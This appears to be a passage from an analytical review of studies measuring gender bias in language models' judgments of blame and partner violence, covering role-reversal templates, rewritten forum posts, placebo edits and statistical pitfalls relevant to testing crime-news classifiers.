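Si and colleagues reversed the roles in every story in their "intimate track", which is about couples, by swapping the genders of the narrator and the partner. In one story, the narrator runs a small beekeeping business with a partner and spends the money set aside for the bees' winter sugar. One version begins "I am a woman" and calls the partner "my boyfriend", and the other begins "I am a man" and calls the partner "my girlfriend". In the "public track", which is about strangers and coworkers, only the narrator's gender changes, and the other person's is never given.

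They gave both versions to ten models and measured, among other things, how often the response put the full blame on the narrator:

| | Intimate track | Public track |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | both genders | the perpetrator's gender |
| Conflicts | money, privacy, emotional blackmail, mild violence, interference with a partner's plans | false accusations, stolen credit at work, disputes over space or resources |
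| Ending | asks if the narrator's reaction is reasonable and what the partner should do | may be a complaint, an excuse or a question |
| Average gap in full blame | 23 points higher for men | 6 points higher for men |

The 17-point difference between the two tracks' gaps may not be due to the victim's gender alone. The intimate track combines the effects of the perpetrator's and the victim's gender, while the public track has only the perpetrator's, but the table shows two other differences. Quarrels between couples give a model more chances to mention insecurity or poor communication, and a post that asks for a verdict prompts one more directly than a rant does. The tracks also differ in how often they mention gender. In a printed story about a couple who train for bird-imitation contests, one word shows the narrator's gender and eight show the partner's. The public stories have a single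 gendered sentence at the start.

A better comparison would rerun the intimate stories with "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at the start and the neutral "my partner" throughout. Any change in the gap would then be due to stating the partner's gender. The templates already contain a blank for the partner, so this would be easy.

All ten models blamed men more often than women in both tracks. In the intimate track, the gap ranged from 7.5 percentage points for Kimi 2.5 to 37.4 for ByteDance's Doubao. Kimi had less room for a gap because it fully blamed 95.7% of the men and 88.2% of the women. Its odds of fully blaming a man were about three times its odds of fully blaming a woman, compared with about five times for Doubao.

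The stories closest to crime news describe mild violence between partners, and their average gap was 19 points. Gaps generally shrank as the behaviour got worse, though they didn't disappear. This agrees with the dispatch audit, in which gender mattered least when the danger was obvious.

Si and colleagues also compared versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B. The base version, trained only to continue text, fully blamed 19.3% of men and 11.8% of women in the intimate track. A version trained further to follow instructions blamed 48.9% and 23.3%, and one trained to reason at length before answering blamed 71.5% and 33.1%. The odds ratio rises from 1.8 to 3.1 to 5.1, so the gap between men and women doesn't grow only because the models blame people more often. This suggests at least some of the asymmetry comes from the later stages of training, though the evidence is from one small model family.

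### A language model as the judge

The responses in GAMA-Bench are free text, so Si and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to turn them into numbers. For blame, it classified each response as blaming the aggressor "fully", both people equally, or mostly the victim.

The judge's input also included the original conflict and who the two people were, so it could have rated the same sentence as harsher when the model addressed it to a man. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, was also one of the ten models under test, and its own responses in the intimate track had a gap of 22.3 points. If its judgments have the same bias, some of the measured gap may come from them rather than from the responses being judged.

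The team repeated the scoring with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The average gaps in full blame were then about 27 and 6 points, and across all the measures the two judges agreed on the direction of the gap 97.5% of the time. This rules out a quirk of one judge but not a shared bias, because GPT-5.4 was also given the genders and its own responses had a gap of 22.3 points too.

Human readers provide a better check. Three volunteers with backgrounds in sociology compared 200 pairs of responses, without seeing the original posts, and chose which response in each pair assigned more blame. The judge's choice matched the majority's 78% of the time. This makes it unlikely that the asymmetry is an artifact of the judge, but it can't confirm that the gap is 23 points, because the volunteers didn't rate how much more blame one response assigned.

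Even with the posts hidden, the responses could reveal the narrator's gender. In one story, a truck driver pretends to be too shaky to reverse on a cliff road so that the other driver will back up. Kimi told the man that his manipulation was a problem, but praised the woman's "masterclass in de-escalation" and called her "the lady trucker". Replacing gendered words in the responses before a person or model scores them would remove most of this risk.

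Across the whole public track, Kimi fully blamed 84.3% of men and 82.5% of women, the smallest gap of the ten models, so judging it by the truck story alone would be misleading.

### Abuse, torture and a nuclear apocalypse

In the third experiment, which uses no story, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten models whether it is "ok to abuse a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse". The other versions of the question replaced "a woman" with "a man", "abuse" with "torture", or both. The researchers asked each question 50 times, each time in a new chat, and the models answered with a number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

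The design comes from *Surprising gender biases in GPT* (Fulgu and Capraro, 2024), which applied it to GPT-4. Fulgu and Capraro suspected that developers had trained the model to be especially careful about issues in public debates on gender, which include abuse of women but mostly not torture. A model that is more protective of women in general should rate both acts as worse when the victim is a woman, while a model that is more protective only against one kind of violence should do so just for abuse. GPT-4 showed a clear difference only for abuse. It rated abusing a woman 1 and abusing a man 4.2, where a lower rating means a stronger objection. It rated torturing a woman 4.25 and torturing a man 4.74, a difference small enough to be chance.

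Two years later, the pattern depends on the model:

| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

GPT-5.5 looks generally protective of women, with gaps of 5.06 points for abuse and 4.22 for torture. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a gap of 5.52 for abuse and none for torture, so it seems to show the old GPT-4's pattern more strongly. But its torture ratings are at the top of the scale, which could hide a smaller objection to torturing women.

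The bottom three models show no gender gap because each always gave the same answer. Llama and Copilot always rejected the violence and DeepSeek always accepted it, so a fairness score based only on the gap would rate opposite moral positions as equally good. Such a score also wouldn't predict how the same models answer less extreme questions. DeepSeek V3.2, an earlier model from the same company, had the largest average gender gap in the dispatch audit.

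Separating general protectiveness from a reaction to abuse requires testing whether the gap for abuse differs from the gap for torture. Fulgu and Capraro did this for GPT-4. Bolzoni and Capraro tested each gap separately, which can mislead. They describe Mistral Small 4 as reversing the usual pattern because its gap was significant for torture (1.36 points) but not for abuse (0.66). Those gaps differ by 0.70 points, with a standard error of about 0.5, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

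The two verbs differ in meaning as well as in their place in public debate. "Abuse" is vaguer than "torture" and may suggest sexual violence. Torture for information is a familiar plot, but it is hard to imagine how abusing someone could stop a nuclear war. A model may therefore assume different details for a woman than for a man.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 sometimes refused to answer, but only when the victim was a woman. Fable refused 16 of the 50 questions about abusing a woman. Bolzoni and Capraro left these refusals out of the averages, which gives Fable a gap of 0.27 points for abuse. Counting each refusal as "strongly disagree" would raise the gap to about 1.5. Testers of classifiers should likewise report missing answers separately for each version.

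### Why 50 repeats are still one sentence

The t statistic for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on abuse is 35, large enough to show that the model answers these two sentences differently almost every time. But another 50 answers to the same sentences wouldn't show how the model would respond if the question said "hurt" or "beat" instead of "abuse", or "save a city" instead of "prevent a nuclear apocalypse".

Miller's analysis makes the limit precise. If a test has *n* different wordings and asks each one *K* times, then:

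> variance of the average = (variance between wordings + variance between repeats / K) / n

Raising the number of repeats, *K*, from 50 to 5,000 almost eliminates the variance between repeats, but only raising the number of wordings, *n*, reduces the variance between wordings. Here *n* is 1 for each of the four conditions, so we can't estimate from the data how much the wording matters. Bolzoni and Capraro acknowledge that they tested one language and one framing.

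For some models, more repeats add nothing. Qwen3.6 answered 1 every time for abusing a woman and 7 every time for abusing a man. The t statistic is then undefined, because its formula divides by the standard deviation, which is zero. Asking once with each of 50 wordings would have required the same number of answers and been much more informative.

### The one experiment with all four versions

None of these questions names a perpetrator, so they measure only the effect of the victim's gender. Fulgu and Capraro's earlier paper has another experiment that comes closer to a role-reversal test. A bomb expert, Andrew or Amanda, can disarm a nuclear bomb only by kidnapping and hurting an innocent person, Adam or Anna. GPT-4 rated whether the violence was acceptable, 20 times for each combination. The reported averages and differences give these results:

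| Version | Acceptability, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| M→F | 1.75 |
| F→M | 6.40 |
| M→M | 3.85 |
| F→F | 3.10 |

The reversal gap is −4.65 points. Compared with the version in which both people are men, making the perpetrator a woman raises the rating by 2.55 points and making the victim a woman lowers it by 2.10, so the two changes contribute similar amounts to the gap. These results come from one story and one model, GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

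Fulgu and Capraro also asked GPT-4 to rank the acts from their other questions, such as abusing a woman and abusing a man, in a single list. The gender difference disappeared in this ranking. They conclude that the bias is implicit and disappears when the model judges the acts directly. A simpler explanation is that listing both genders side by side makes the comparison obvious. Under either explanation, a role-reversal test should never put both versions in the same prompt.

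### From templates to newspapers

Blank roles could work for crime reports too. Here is an invented example:

> [PERPETRATOR], 31, hit [VICTIM] with a bottle in a car park on Friday evening, police said. The two had argued about a debt. [VICTIM] needed stitches.

A program can produce all four versions by filling in names. None of them is the original, so no version has more traces of editing than another, and there are no pronouns to get wrong. No model can recognise the case from its training data. The tester can also change one detail at a time, which is rarely possible with real reports. Replacing the stitches with a bruise, for instance, can help show when gender starts to matter.

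A drawback of writing scenarios for the test is that the tester decides what a crime looks like. GAMA-Bench dropped plots with hints of gender, which makes sense for a controlled test but favours conflicts that could happen to anyone. Much of the crime news these classifiers handle is about sexual violence, stalking and attacks on pregnant women, and many of those stories would be dropped for the same reason. Plots written by language models may also be more typical and tidier than real events.

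The speaker and the timing differ as well. In GAMA-Bench, the perpetrator tells the story and wants approval. In an emergency call, a victim or witness asks for help before anyone knows the outcome. A reporter usually writes later and can mention the injuries and the arrest. If models favour women mainly when the danger is unclear, as the dispatch audit suggests, the gap might be smaller for a news label such as "violence occurred". The audit is less useful for victim-blaming, which remains a matter of judgment even when every fact is known.

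A classifier trained on newspapers may also behave oddly on three sentences with no headline, quotations or background. Rewriting accounts of real events, as Prama and colleagues did with relationship posts, preserves more of the messiness of real text but gives researchers somewhat less control.

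## Experiments with real accounts rewritten

Two studies from 2026 took people's posts about their own lives and rewrote each one in all four gender versions. Prama and colleagues asked models whether the posts described partner violence, and Sharma and colleagues asked whether the writers were in the wrong. The narrator in both studies is one of the two parties, whereas a reporter is normally neither the perpetrator nor the victim.

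### Partner violence in 475 forum posts

In the partner-violence study, the writer is always the victim and may not yet recognise the partner's behaviour as abuse. A program made the four versions by changing pronouns, family words, names and gender tags. The study follows the World Health Organization's definition of partner violence, which covers harm by any current or former partner, so the correct answer shouldn't depend on which of the two is the man.

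The table shows how often each model answered "yes" when asked if a post described partner violence. The columns put the perpetrator first, unlike the study's own labels:

| Model | M→F | F→M | M→M | F→F | Reversal gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 16.24% | 12.24% | 17.09% | 14.77% | 4.0 |
| Grok 3 | 19.71% | 16.35% | 19.92% | 16.14% | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.28% | 31.50% | 35.52% | 35.52% | 0.8 |
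| Llama 4 | 31.08% | 30.59% | 36.29% | 40.08% | 0.5 |

All four models found partner violence slightly more often when a man harmed a woman. The net difference was 19 posts for GPT, 16 for Grok, about four for Gemini and about two for Llama.

The paper doesn't report how many answers changed between the M→F and F→M versions, so the published figures aren't enough to run McNemar's test on the gap. GPT answered "yes" to 77 of the M→F texts and 58 of the F→M texts, a net difference of 19. The approximate version of the test gives a p-value below 0.05 for that difference if GPT changed its answer on no more than 93 posts, which means at least 21 posts got a "yes" in both versions. That is very likely, since the stories are the same. Grok would need an overlap of at least 53 posts out of a possible 78, which is plausible but less certain. Llama's difference of two posts is negligible.

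The paper gives more prominence to a much larger figure for Llama, a drop of 9.5 points from its rate for F→F (40.08%) to its rate for F→M, where the perpetrator is a woman and the victim a man. This comparison changes only the victim's gender, but that also turns a couple of two women into a straight couple. When the man and the woman trade roles, Llama's rate changes by half a point.

### Llama reacts to same-gender couples

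Llama's two highest rates are for M→M and F→F. In percentage points, averaging the single swaps gives these separate effects:

| Model | Perpetrator is a woman | Victim is a woman | Couple has the same gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | −3.2 | +0.8 | +1.7 |
| Grok 3 | −3.6 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 | +1.7 | +2.1 | +7.4 |

GPT and Grok detected less partner violence when the perpetrator was a woman, and the victim's gender made little difference. Llama mainly detected more of it in same-gender couples.

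Prama and colleagues call a female perpetrator a consistent negative predictor of recognising abuse. But their coefficient for female perpetrators compares them with male perpetrators only when the victim is a man. When the victim is a woman, the comparison must also include the interaction term. Llama's odds of finding partner violence are then about 1.5 times as high for a female perpetrator as for a male one, the opposite of the stated pattern. Only Grok's odds fall by about the same amount for both victim genders when the perpetrator is a woman.

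They also suggest that Llama compensates when both people are women, citing a very large interaction for abuse through technology, such as tracking a partner's phone. But Llama reported this kind of abuse more often whether both people were women or both were men, in 5.5% of the F→F texts and 5.1% of the M→M texts, compared with less than 2% of the texts about a man and a woman.

The rewriting could be the cause. Nearly all the M→M and F→F texts are rewrites, compared with a little over half of the others. If the edits left odd sentences that made Llama more likely to report abuse, the result would look like an effect of same-gender couples. The team could check this without new data by comparing original M→F posts with those the program turned into M→F.

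This problem would affect the reversal gap much less, because the original posts included similar numbers of M→F and F→M stories. Even if rewriting a post raised the chance of a "yes" by ten points, the gap would change by only about half a point.

### Intent and physical abuse

The models also judged whether the perpetrator seemed to want power and control over the victim. Llama has the largest reversal gap, at 10.2 points (31.92% for M→F and 21.73% for F→M), followed by GPT at 4.9, Grok at 3.8 and Gemini at 0.6. The paper highlights an 18.1-point drop for Llama, but that is again the single swap from F→F to F→M.

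The victim's gender accounts for almost all of Llama's gap on intent. Averaged over the two single swaps, making the victim a woman raises the rate by 10.6 points, while making the perpetrator a woman changes it by 0.4. A model can show little gender bias in labelling whether violence occurred but more in labelling motive. This is a reason to test labels about motive or control separately from the label "violence occurred" in crime news.

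Of the study's categories, physical abuse is the closest to what most crime reports describe, and it shows no consistent gap between the two versions. GPT and Grok reported it 0.4 percentage points more often in the F→M versions, Gemini's rates were almost equal, and Llama reported it 1.3 points more often in the M→F versions. But no model found physical abuse in more than 6% of the texts, so these differences come from a few posts. The gaps were larger for emotional abuse, at 4.2 points for GPT and 3.6 for Grok.

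### Gaps in the evidence

Prama and colleagues acknowledge that experts didn't label the posts. If GPT finds partner violence in 16% of M→F texts and 12% of F→M texts, it may be missing abuse of men, exaggerating abuse of women, or both. The definition implies that the two rates should be equal, but not what they should be. Only an explicit "yes" counted, so some of the gap could also come from answers that changed to "unclear" rather than "no".

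The team set the temperature to 1.0, which makes answers vary from run to run, and didn't report repeated runs. They also didn't use placebo edits. This makes it hard to judge how large a gap is compared with the models' ordinary variation, although random changes alone wouldn't consistently favour one version.

The published table also contains a likely error. Gemini's F→F and M→M rows are identical to two decimal places on all ten questions, which is very unlikely with separate answers at that temperature. The regression results imply the same equality, so the duplication probably happened in the data and not in typing the table. Gemini's reversal gap doesn't use these rows, but its single-swap results do, so they are unreliable.

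Other details don't match either. The set has 475 posts, but Grok's percentages correspond to 477 posts per version and the other models' to 473 or 474. The OpenAI model is listed as a version of GPT-5 in the text but as GPT-4o in the regression table. These discrepancies are too small to create a four-point gap, but they are a reason to rerun the analysis before relying on differences of one or two points.

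### Blame in 11,270 quarrels

Sharma and colleagues used a much larger set of posts and kept only those where at least 70% of the forum's votes agreed. Four models judged whether the writer was at fault in each version. A verdict of "everyone is at fault" counted as blaming the writer, and "no one is at fault" counted as clearing them.

Paid online readers checked 100 of the rewrites, with three readers for each. They rated the texts 4.2 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.4 for coherence on average, and a majority of readers found no contradiction in 97% of the texts. In the team's audit of 50 rewrites, the readers' majority answer matched the intended gender in 88% of cases for each party, though some mismatches were the readers' mistakes.

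The writer's gender was wrong or unclear in 8% of the audited texts, which would make its effect look somewhat smaller than it is. If all of those texts showed the opposite gender, the measured effect would shrink by about a sixth. That is far too little to explain the difference between the two parties in these results:

| Model | Flip rate | Flips favouring women | Writer is a woman (log-odds) | Other person is a woman (log-odds) | Reversal gap (log-odds) | Reversal gap (points) |
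|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.2% | 73% | −0.73 | +2.09 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 73% | −0.43 | +2.22 | 2.7 | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 (32B version) | 6.3% | 64% | −0.30 | +1.24 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 19.1% | 64% | −0.09 | +1.00 | 1.1 | 10.5 |

The flip rates come from changing one person's gender at a time. A flip favours women if changing the writer to a woman moves the model's verdict from blaming the writer to clearing them, or if changing the other person to a woman moves it the opposite way. The reversal gap in log-odds is the other person's coefficient minus the writer's, and the gap in points is calculated from the net flips for each party.

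The other person's gender accounts for most of the gap in every model, from about 74% for Llama to 92% for Qwen. In one post, the writer refuses to move near a partner's university because the degree doesn't seem worth the rent and debt. All four models classified a man who wrote this about his boyfriend as not at fault, but all except DeepSeek classified him as at fault when the post was about his girlfriend. In GPT-5 mini's output, declining an expensive move was reasonable in the boyfriend version, but in the girlfriend version both people were at fault and he had pressured her over her career.

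Llama has the largest gap in log-odds but one of the smaller gaps in percentage points. The regression estimates that Llama has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of blaming the writer of a typical post when both people are men. Making the other person a woman multiplies those odds by eight, but there is still almost no chance of blame. The verdict changes come from a minority of posts that were already close calls. At least one single swap changed Llama's verdict on 10% of the posts and Qwen's on 36%.

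### Random changes and lopsided flips

To measure how stable the verdicts were, Sharma and colleagues collected five verdicts on each version of 150 posts. On average, 90–93% of GPT-5 mini's verdicts matched its majority verdict on the same text. The figures were 92–94% for Qwen, 94–96% for DeepSeek and 98–99% for Llama.

These percentages sound high, but two verdicts on the same text can differ more often than they suggest. If one verdict in five is the odd one out, 20% of the verdicts disagree with the majority, but 40% of the possible pairs disagree with each other. With a three-to-two split, the figures are 40% and 60%. The expected disagreement between two runs is therefore one and a half to two times the share of verdicts outside the majority:

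| Model | Disagreement between two runs on one text | Flip rate after a gender swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | about 10–20% | 10.7% |
| Qwen 32B | about 9–16% | 19.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 (32B version) | about 6–12% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | about 2–4% | 5.2% |

Rerunning GPT-5 mini or DeepSeek on the same text could produce about as many flips as swapping a gender, so most of their flips may be random. The direction of the flips is better evidence of bias than their number. When the other person's gender changed, GPT-5 mini's verdict moved in favour of women 2,263 times and against them 447 times.

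### When the person judged did nothing wrong

In the blame study, the forum had cleared the writer in about four out of five posts, and in many of those the other person had behaved badly, so the writer isn't necessarily a perpetrator. This changes what the coefficients mean, because the effect of the second person's gender is a victim effect in a crime report but a perpetrator effect in a post where that person is the wrongdoer.

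Sharma and colleagues interpret their main result as models judging conduct more harshly when it affects a woman. That fits posts in which the writer did something wrong. When the woman was at fault, the same result means that the models shift some of the blame from her to the writer she wronged, which also favours women but looks more like victim-blaming.

The forum's verdicts suggest that the second kind of case is common. Among posts where changing the other person to a woman made a model switch to blaming the writer, the forum had cleared the writer in 56% of cases for Llama and 74% for Qwen, with the other two models in between.

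The models also favored women when they rated the other person in a sample of the posts on scales from 1 to 10. A woman scored 0.3 to 0.5 points higher than a man in the same story for reasonableness and 0.3 to 0.6 points lower for responsibility for the conflict. She also scored higher for harm suffered and sympathy deserved. So the models seem to judge her conduct more leniently as well as treat her as more deserving of sympathy, though the ratings came from separate prompts and don't show what caused the verdicts.

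It would help to repeat the regression separately for posts where the forum blamed the writer and posts where it cleared them. The first group is closer to a role-reversal test on crimes, with the writer as the perpetrator. The forum's votes aren't a perfect guide to who was at fault, since its members saw only the original genders and may have their own biases.

### Why the two studies disagree about whose gender matters

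In both studies, every model had a reversal gap in the same direction. The models more readily found abuse, or blamed the writer, when the perpetrator or writer was a man and the other person a woman than when the roles were reversed. Si and colleagues found a gap in the same direction with invented conflicts. But in the partner-violence study, the gap for GPT and Grok came mainly from the perpetrator's gender, while in the blame study it came mainly from the gender of the person affected for all four models.

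One possible explanation is that the narrator is the victim in the partner-violence posts but the person under judgment in the blame posts. In both studies, the gender of the person who isn't telling the story usually affects the models' output more than the narrator's does. This may be because the text usually repeats that person's gender far more often, as in the contact-lens post.

Llama 4's judgments of intent don't fit this explanation, because they depended almost entirely on the narrator's gender. The partner-violence prompt also gave the model both people's genders, which should reduce the imbalance. A direct test would be to rewrite the same posts in the third person, with equal numbers of gender words for each party, and check whether the same person's gender still has the larger effect. Until someone does this, neither study can be used to predict whether the perpetrator's or the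 victim's gender would matter more in a news report, where both people are referred to as "he" or "she".

The sizes of the gaps also differ, though less than the odds ratios make it seem. Most of Prama and colleagues' odds ratios match those calculated from the raw percentages. Sharma and colleagues' odds ratios describe the change within a single post, and these are much larger than ratios calculated from raw percentages when posts vary as widely as theirs do. The reversal gaps are 0.5 to 4.0 percentage points for partner violence and 3.5 to 10.5 for blame.

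The remaining difference probably has several causes. Fault in a quarrel is more open to interpretation than whether a post describes partner violence, so a model's learned gender associations can affect its answer more. The two studies also had no models in common, and one edited its texts with a program while the other used GPT-4o.

The gap in blame also appears outside romantic couples. Sharma and colleagues repeated their regression on 6,855 posts about people who weren't romantic partners, such as relatives, friends and coworkers. Llama's reversal gap fell from 2.8 to 2.2 and Qwen's from 1.1 to about 0.9, but the other person's gender still had a significant effect in all four models. Similar gaps could therefore exist for reports of violence between relatives or neighbours.

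The effect also persisted when the team told three of the models to answer as a person from one of 19 countries, including Norway and Pakistan. But the posts were still in English, so this is only weak evidence of how the models would treat news in Spanish or French.

### The nearest tests on news and crime texts

No computer-science preprint seems to report a swap test on crime news. One similar experiment uses news-related text and another uses descriptions of real crimes, but neither swaps perpetrator and victim.

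*Unequal Verdicts* (2026) had six models judge statements as true or false, and changed the gender in the speaker's job title. Between 5.8% and 23.6% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model and which two versions were compared. The person whose gender changed was only the source of a claim, so the experiment can't show how models treat perpetrators and victims, but it suggests that a few gendered words can affect judgments of third-person text.

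The experiment on crimes is more informative. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) gave models the facts of real Chinese criminal cases and asked them to act as a judge and give a sentence in months. They varied 65 characteristics of the people and the trial one at a time, including the gender of the defendant and of the victim. Each change was a single statement, such as "Defendant is female."

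The paper states that models generally treated female defendants more leniently when gender mattered, but the results in its appendix point the other way. At least six models gave women significantly longer sentences, by about 4% to 11%, and three gave them shorter ones, by about 3% to 4%. The victim's gender rarely mattered. Three models gave significantly different sentences when the victim was a woman, and in one of them the sentences were shorter. With 15 models and a significance threshold of 0.1, chance alone would be expected to produce one or two such results.

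This pattern is very different from the one in the blame study, where the other person's gender mattered most and the models were lenient towards women. In the sentencing experiment, three models show significant effects for the gender of both parties. If the two effects simply add up, GLM-4 would give a man who harmed a woman a sentence about 4% longer than it would give a woman who harmed a man. A small DeepSeek model would give the man a sentence 2% shorter than the woman's, and a small Qwen model would give him one 11% shorter.

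These figures have limitations. The added sentence could contradict the case description, and the models were instructed to treat the added sentence as correct when it did. The cases also cover many kinds of crime, and in a fraud or theft the victim's gender may seem irrelevant. All the models date from January 2024 to January 2025, and the sentences they imposed differed from the real ones by more than five years on average. Sentencing is also a different task from deciding whether an article describes partner violence.

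Even so, the sentencing experiment is the only one of the three larger tests on real accounts in which a third person describes the crime, and it doesn't reproduce the gap in favour of women. The forum studies are good evidence that gender can change a model's judgment of a personal conflict. They justify running the test on a crime-news classifier but don't establish the direction of any bias it might find.

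## Placebo edits and general instability

A role reversal can change a classifier's answer simply because it changes the text. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured this effect with 919 exam questions that describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis. They kept only questions where the patient's gender was medically irrelevant. Swapping the gender words changed 14.9% of the answers from a model with 8 billion parameters. Paraphrasing one sentence instead changed 14.1%, and the difference is small enough to be chance (p = 0.27).

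Without the second figure, readers would probably conclude that the patient's gender changed about one diagnosis in seven. A model with 70 billion parameters was more stable. The gender swap changed 7.4% of its answers, slightly more than the 6.0% changed by the paraphrase (p = 0.04).

The paraphrase is a placebo edit, a change of wording that shouldn't affect the answer.

### Why no edit changes only gender

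Changing Daniel Price to Rachel Price changes the attacker's gender, but also the name's spelling, how common it is and how the model splits it into fragments. Similarly, the classifier may have seen "brother" in different kinds of stories than "sister". Yang and colleagues call such an edit a compound treatment, a term from epidemiology. If a doctor prescribes a drug and bed rest together, the patient's recovery doesn't show which of them worked.

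Different ways of signalling the same gender can also have different effects. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) gave three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled the user's race or gender through a first name, an explicit label or an earlier conversation, and also used dialect for race. Signals of the same type shifted the answers for Black and white users in almost the same way (a correlation of 0.98), while different types of signal for the same racial group produced less similar shifts (0.66). The size of the racial gap, and sometimes its direction, depended on the signal. The results for gender were similar.

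Some side effects of an edit vary from report to report and average out over a large set. Others recur in every pair. If a tester always replaces Daniel with Rachel, any unusual effect of the name "Rachel" on the classifier will shift every score in the same direction, and adding more reports won't remove that shift.

### A paraphrase of the same size

A placebo edit has to change about as much text as the gender swap. Yang and colleagues paraphrased 100 patient descriptions to different degrees and asked a model whether each patient could manage at home. Changing 5% of the text altered 6% of the answers, and changing 60% altered 14%. Comparing a gender swap with a heavy paraphrase would therefore understate the swap's effect, and comparing it with a very light one would overstate it.

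To match each paraphrase to its gender swap, they calculated the share of tokens (words and word fragments) the swap changed. They then had GPT-5.2 paraphrase the original text, with up to 50 attempts to change the same share of tokens to within half a percentage point. In one description, the only sign of gender is "28F", so the matching paraphrase also changes a single token, turning a "somewhat intense ache" into a "fairly intense ache".

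Each text now has an original, a gender-swapped version and a paraphrase. The next step is to measure how far each edit moves the model's probabilities from the original. One measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all:

> JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(k)·log₂[P(k)/M(k)] + ½ Σ Q(k)·log₂[Q(k)/M(k)]

P and Q are the probabilities before and after the edit, M is their average, and the sums run over the possible answers k. Suppose a classifier gives a report a 0.9 probability of being "partner violence" and 0.1 of being "other", and a role reversal changes these to 0.7 and 0.3. The averages are 0.8 and 0.2, so the divergence is:

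> ½ [0.9·log₂(0.9/0.8) + 0.1·log₂(0.1/0.2)] + ½ [0.7·log₂(0.7/0.8) + 0.3·log₂(0.3/0.2)] ≈ 0.047

If a matched paraphrase moves the probability from 0.9 to only 0.85, its divergence is about 0.004. The role reversal's divergence for this report is then 0.043 higher than the placebo's. Neither edit changes the label at a threshold of 0.5.

Every report gives one such difference, and a paired t-test checks whether the average is above zero. But the divergence doesn't show whether the probability rose or fell, so it would also be 0.047 if the probability had risen from 0.7 to 0.9.

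To find the direction, Yang and colleagues use a regression. They code each swap as +1 if it turns a man into a woman and −1 if it turns a woman into a man, then fit:

> log-odds after the swap − log-odds after the paraphrase = β·(direction of the swap) + error

A negative β means that rewriting a person as a woman lowers the score. Wording effects that raise the score in some texts and lower it in others mostly cancel out in β, but a consistent gender effect remains.

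### Gender in medical answers and in biographies

Yang and colleagues used this method to recheck MedPerturb, a medical benchmark whose original study reported that models were more sensitive than human experts to a patient's gender and writing style. The new analysis covered two Llama models, three yes-or-no questions about care, and four edits: swapping the gender, removing it, adding hesitant phrases and adding colourful language. With five measures of change, there were 120 tests. Only five were significant after correction for the number of tests, and all involved colourful language and the smaller model.

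None of the 60 gender tests was significant. Each used only 100 patient descriptions, however, so a small gender effect could have gone unnoticed.

The method does detect large effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", the gender swap changed 87% of the smaller model's answers, far more than the paraphrase did. To check that the method doesn't flag irrelevant edits, the team made patients one year older and asked the same question. On four of the five measures, this edit changed the answers no more than a paraphrase did, and the fifth result was borderline (p = 0.046).

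The clearest gender bias appeared in a different task, in which the models read 4,472 short biographies and chose whether each person was a professor or a nurse. For Qwen3-32B, changing the person from a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.49, which multiplies the odds by about 0.6. The p-value was far below one in a billion. The gender swap still changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did, because most biographies were far from the threshold (their log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20).

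Omitting the test of direction can therefore hide a real bias. Yang and colleagues also reanalysed DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, using 70 scenarios. Changing a person from white to Black raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. No demographic change moved the answers significantly more than a paraphrase did, so they describe the signal as indistinguishable from the reaction to a paraphrase. But they tested only the size of the shifts here, which doesn't rule out a consistent preference. A paraphrase that raised half the scores by one unit and lowered the other half by one unit would match the demographic change in size, but its average effect would be zero.

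### How flips can hide a bias

The same problem affects flip rates. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, studied models that make medical decisions and derived a formula for yes-or-no answers that vary from run to run. For one case, it is:

> expected flip rate = average flip rate from rerunning each version + (difference in the probability of "yes")²

Because the difference is squared, a shift of ten percentage points adds only one point to the flip rate.

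Imagine a test with 2,000 crime reports. The classifier always gives 1,600 of them the same label, whatever the genders. The other 400 are borderline, and it labels them "partner violence" 55% of the time in the M→F version and 45% of the time in the F→M version. These are the expected results:

| | Labels that change | Label lost | Label gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| M→F version run twice | 198 (9.9%) | 99 | 99 |
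| M→F changed to F→M | 202 (10.1%) | 121 | 81 |

The role reversal and the placebo have almost equal flip rates, but the role reversal removes the label 40 more times than it adds it (McNemar's test, p ≈ 0.005). A flip rate no higher than the placebo's therefore doesn't show that a classifier is fair.

Random variation can be large. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reran identical cases on six models, between 2.5% and 23.7% of pairs of answers differed, depending on the model.

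In the fake-news study *Unequal Verdicts*, much of the apparent gender sensitivity may be instability of this kind. The study tested each of its 8,243 statements with a male, a female and a neutral job title for the speaker. Llama-3.2 3B changed its verdict on 23.6% of statements when the title changed from male to female, and on at least 23.1% when it changed from neutral to either gendered title. The study calls this "instability bias", but it had no placebo edit. It ran every model five times but didn't report how often a model gave different verdicts with the same title, so readers can't tell how much of the 23.6% is due to gender.

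The directional effects were much smaller. Llama-3.2 3B called statements false 2.2 percentage points more often when the speaker was a man than when the speaker was a woman. Two other models had a gap of 2.3 points in the same direction, two had gaps of less than one point in the opposite direction, and GPT-4.1 Mini had no significant gap.

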